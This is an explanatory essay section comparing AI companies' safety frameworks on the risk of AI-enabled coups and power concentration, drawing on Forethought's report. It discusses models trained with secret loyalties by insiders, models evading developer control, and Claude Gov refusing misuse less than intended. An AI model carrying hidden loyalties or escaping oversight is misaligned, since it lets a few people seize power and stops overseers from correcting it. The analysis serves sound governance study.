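xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies. In February 2026 Musk announced that it would merge with his rocket company SpaceX, creating a business valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). xAI has continued to issue a framework under its own name.

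In the version of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) named two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It focused on requests that could foreseeably lead to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, but xAI applied it only to weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, so a coup in which soldiers shot and killed 200 people would not have counted.

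xAI's rules for what Grok should refuse were broader. Its models were to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others, and to apply extra safeguards when a request risked large-scale violence. In case A, this should stop someone who asks for help with a violent coup. It is less clear what happens if the plan is to install loyal officials and ignore the courts.

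On 31 December 2025 xAI (2025) issued a new version to comply with a California law on transparency in frontier AI, keeping the same two categories. On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) changed the list to four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It took the term "harmful manipulation" from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

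xAI also describes harm more broadly than before. Depending on the scenario, the damage may be to people's health or safety, to their fundamental rights or to society in general. A coup would damage fundamental rights even if nobody died. But xAI's four domains don't include one, and it has little to say about the domain closest to politics. It explains separately how it addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, and has no matching explanation for manipulation.

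xAI's written security commitments have become stronger. In 2025 it said its protections were enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. In June 2026 it promised to maintain a security goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers and insiders. The measures it lists include encrypting model weights, limiting access by role and monitoring for unauthorised transfers. These are better suited to preventing theft than to case B, where somebody with legitimate access may have trained the loyalty into the model.

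One of xAI's safeguards could increase the risk in case C. To reduce risk, xAI may offer the full functionality of its models only to "a limited set of trusted parties, partners, and government agencies". That could give these groups the exclusive access that Forethought warned about.

### The documents side by side

The last column gives the passage that comes nearest to power concentration.

| Document | Date | Risks named | Harm threshold | Nearest passage |
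| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research agenda by Shah and colleagues | April 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Significant harm to humanity; society decides the exact level | AI may concentrate power in the people who control it; dictatorships may become locked in |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe" harm, without a figure | Harmful manipulation; automated AI research may worsen structural risks |
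| Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, Meta | 7 April 2026 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks; loss of control | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Models should not seek power coercively |
| Risk Management Framework, xAI | 20 August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Extra safeguards against large-scale violence |
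| Frontier AI Framework, xAI | 30 June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Severe or systemic harm, which may include harm to fundamental rights | Harmful manipulation |

These lists can change quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers version 3.0 of Google's framework, Meta's 2025 framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, but all three companies have since revised them. Meta has added loss of control, and xAI has added manipulation. OpenAI also adopted manipulation as a category in May 2026, in a document about its legal obligations.

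Neither addition does much to address case C. Meta and xAI define loss of control much as OpenAI does, so that category doesn't cover a leader whose AI systems obey orders.

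## The explanations for the omissions, and how well they hold up

None of the four companies discusses coups in its safety framework or explains there why it left them out. Some have given reasons for setting aside related risks, such as propaganda, but outsiders have to judge whether those reasons also apply to coups. Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

### Developers cannot fix political problems

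Google DeepMind and OpenAI have said something similar about related risks. DeepMind set structural risks aside partly because many of them need new norms or institutions, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion partly because it wanted society-wide solutions. Applying the same reasoning to coups is an outsider's inference.

This explanation is partly true. If an army buys robots that obey only the president, no AI company can make the courts object. Forethought addresses much of its own advice to governments: buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

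But Forethought also has a list for developers:

- They should write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications and government contracts. AI systems that do research should refuse to plant secret loyalties or get around security.
- They should audit models for secret loyalties, including the training data and the code used in training.
- Their information security should be strong enough to stop senior executives, as well as outsiders, from using models without guardrails.
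- They should tell others what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent parties access to the same capabilities.

Secret loyalties are the clearest counterexample to the claim that developers can't help reduce the risk. A legislature can require an audit, but the developer controls the model, data and code that auditors need to see. Sharing access to AI capabilities is harder, because the capabilities that would counter a plotter's power may also help someone build a weapon.

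Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking power. It replies that a leader acting alone cannot remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. This explanation therefore works fairly well for slow concentration across a whole economy, but badly for a plot inside an AI company.

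### The risk cannot be measured

OpenAI requires a Tracked Category to be measurable, and Meta wants a causal pathway that its testers can simulate. Neither company has said that coups fail to meet its criteria, so this explanation for the omission is also an inference.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic, which has tried to assess something similar. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and acknowledged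 that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

The tests were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of internal research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic had ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 technical staff Anthropic surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

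Anthropic had no internal consensus on how likely a major shift in power was, but it prioritized the threat because the stakes could be several times those of the other threats in the report. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report externally and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. So a company can assess a risk to the balance of power, and let outsiders check its reasoning, by measuring a capability that would contribute to it.

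The industry has also recognised other risks that it can't measure well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) names autonomous AI behaviour as one of three areas on which consensus is emerging, even though it calls these threats "entirely novel" and says they lack established methods of assessment. OpenAI created its Research Categories for risks at this early stage, and it could include coups there, at least those that might turn violent, without a finished test. Difficulty with measurement may explain why companies have no threshold for coups, but not why they don't list coups as something to study.

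### Other documents handle it

OpenAI has given this explanation for persuasion, but not for coups. In March 2026 it described its Model Spec and Preparedness Framework as complementary. Its usage policies set out what customers may do, and a separate "AI resilience" effort addresses wider disruption to society.

OpenAI also argued against letting models judge what is good for society. It said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, and that models should follow the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it said, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

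This is a good argument, and it is partly about power concentration, since a company whose models refused whatever it considered bad for society would have great political influence. But it is an argument against giving models broad discretion, and OpenAI already has narrow rules that no user can override, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A rule against helping someone overthrow an elected government by force wouldn't need a general theory of the good. It would be much harder to write a rule for lawful steps towards entrenching power, such as an emergency decree.

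Even if it had a rule on coups, the Model Spec couldn't replace a safety framework. OpenAI says the Spec usually describes behaviour it hopes its models will reach within about three months, and that its current models don't fully match the Spec. The company has published tests for compliance with as many of the Spec's statements as possible. But OpenAI's red lines don't mention coups, so tests based on the Spec may never check whether a model would help with one.

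OpenAI also argues that published rules constrain change, because the company has to make any change explicit. This does protect people who use ChatGPT, but it does little to stop executives from retraining a model that only they can use.

### Laws and industry lists do not ask for it

Companies do respond to official lists, which supports this inference. OpenAI and xAI, for example, took up harmful manipulation, a category in the European Union's code of practice.

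California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A general who closely supervised an army of obedient robots could kill thousands of people without any of these three things happening.

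The EU's code is broader. It names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A coup could threaten all three, so signatories can't treat the four named risks as a complete list.

The code may also discourage companies from identifying risks they don't know how to measure, such as coups. Once a signatory identifies a systemic risk, it must define levels of that risk that "are measurable", according to a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

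The Frontier Model Forum's list of risks covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but the Forum compiled it by surveying its members' frameworks, so the list can't explain why the members chose those risks. The Forum also cites two government definitions of a catastrophe. Britain's requires more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, which a bloodless coup might not cause. The American definition includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "government functions", which a coup could cause without killing anyone.

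Companies are free to go further than the law. The first safety frameworks appeared in 2023, before California passed SB 53. Anthropic's main policy uses its own definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", rather than the one in SB 53. The company handles legal requirements in separate documents.

### The idea was new

Forethought published its report on coups on 15 April 2025, the same day OpenAI released version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could hardly have based its categories on the report.

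The worry predates Forethought's work, since OpenAI promised in 2018 not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Google DeepMind researchers also wrote in April 2025 that AI could lock in dictatorships. Forethought added a detailed account of the routes to a coup and matched them with countermeasures, which is roughly what a company needs to start building a threat model.

This explanation became much weaker in 2026. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all revised their frameworks between April and June. OpenAI published a second framework in May and a large revision of the Model Spec on 29 October. All four companies had nearly a year or more to consider the idea. Meta and xAI added other risks during that time, but no company added coups. They may not have had enough time to develop good tests, but they could have listed coups as an emerging risk.

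### Company leaders would be naming themselves as suspects

A framework that addressed Forethought's warning about AI company executives would have to restrict people who help write and apply it, so outsiders have reason to suspect that companies omit the risk out of self-interest.

The companies' documents contain no evidence that anyone left coups out for this reason. Forethought makes no claim about how many people would try to seize power, and argues only that the danger justifies precautions despite that uncertainty. In its most plausible scenarios, the person starts out seeking a much more moderate amount of power, with no plan for a coup. Their motive could be personal glory, an ideology or a belief that not seizing power would lead to something unacceptable, such as a global catastrophe. Such motives would be hard to find in a company's records, and perhaps hard for the person to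 recognise.

Self-interest also doesn't explain the pattern of omissions well. It could explain why companies don't mention plots by chief executives, but they don't mention plots by generals or presidents either. They might avoid mentioning those because governments are valuable customers, though this is also speculation. And Altman has publicly warned about a future in which a few companies like his own hold power.

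Forethought adds that even very powerful people have good reason to want strong protections, because they can't be sure that they would be the ones to win. A chief executive with no ambition to rule may never think of their own position as a threat. The framework would still omit the risk, and the remedy would be the same: somebody outside the chief executive's control has to be able to add a risk to the list.

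### The case against a formal category

Companies may also have good reasons to leave coups out, such as the need to focus. Anthropic argues that it can develop more robust safeguards by concentrating on a few threats than by "spreading ourselves thin" across many.

A threshold for coups could easily be too vague to use. Testers can check whether a model helps a novice grow a particular virus, but someone plotting a coup mostly needs help with planning, writing and administration, which any useful model can provide. If the threshold covered those skills, every useful model would cross it. Forethought has drafted rules for military, cyber, AI research and strategic uses, but it also had to discuss how to handle ambiguous cases.

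Political bias is a more serious problem. When a president defies a court, each side may accuse the other of a coup, and a company with a rule against coups would have to decide who was right. The Frontier Model Forum says the risks in existing frameworks are generally acknowledged across countries, whereas culture may shape how people see other risks. If an American company decided which foreign governments were legitimate, it would be exercising the kind of unaccountable power that the category should prevent.

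A leader could also use coup prevention as a pretext. Rulers who fear coups have often filled their armies with relatives and loyalists. A chief executive could similarly claim to be protecting the company from disloyal staff while putting allies in charge of training and security. A government could use the same argument to take over a company.

These objections are strong against a rule that lets one office decide who holds power legitimately. They are much weaker against a ban on secret loyalties, which applies no matter who would benefit, and against a requirement that people with different bosses approve changes to a model's training. A company could start with these two measures and leave the disputed cases for later, but it would still need outsiders to check that the approvers weren't all allies.

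### How far Anthropic's rules reach Anthropic

Anthropic shows that a company can write an explicit rule about illegitimate power. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, counts a global takeover by a group of people among the most catastrophic outcomes, and says that this group could include Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes the next line: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." OpenAI's red lines contain no statement as direct about requests from OpenAI itself.

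The rule is only as strong as the training behind it, which Anthropic controls. A critic in Lawfare points out that Anthropic keeps ultimate authority under the constitution. The company also makes versions of its models that refuse less. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Gov, a model for American national security customers, was significantly more willing to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. The finding shows that refusals can weaken in a model built for a government, though it doesn't show that Claude Gov would help with a coup.

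Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no category for coups either, but version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, includes a recommendation that directly addresses case C, in which leaders openly use an obedient model to entrench themselves. Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, a developer should show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access couldn't use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO".

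However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. It makes an exception if it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay development and deployment if necessary until it had a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that it had contained the risk. Exclusive access would be most dangerous when a company has a large lead, so the exception applies at the right time, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is that far ahead.

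Some of Anthropic's other plans don't depend on its competitors. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from the constitution. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also includes preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself". These measures would help with case B, in which an insider plants a secret loyalty. But in February the company said its security standard for its most capable models didn't cover sophisticated insiders, and that stopping them would take more investment than it had made.

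Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But the board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and at least 200 employees receive each report unredacted. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework unless the board steps in.

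These arrangements may soon be tested harder. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported signs in August 2026 that its models were accelerating automated research. The company also had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and had no plan to release it.
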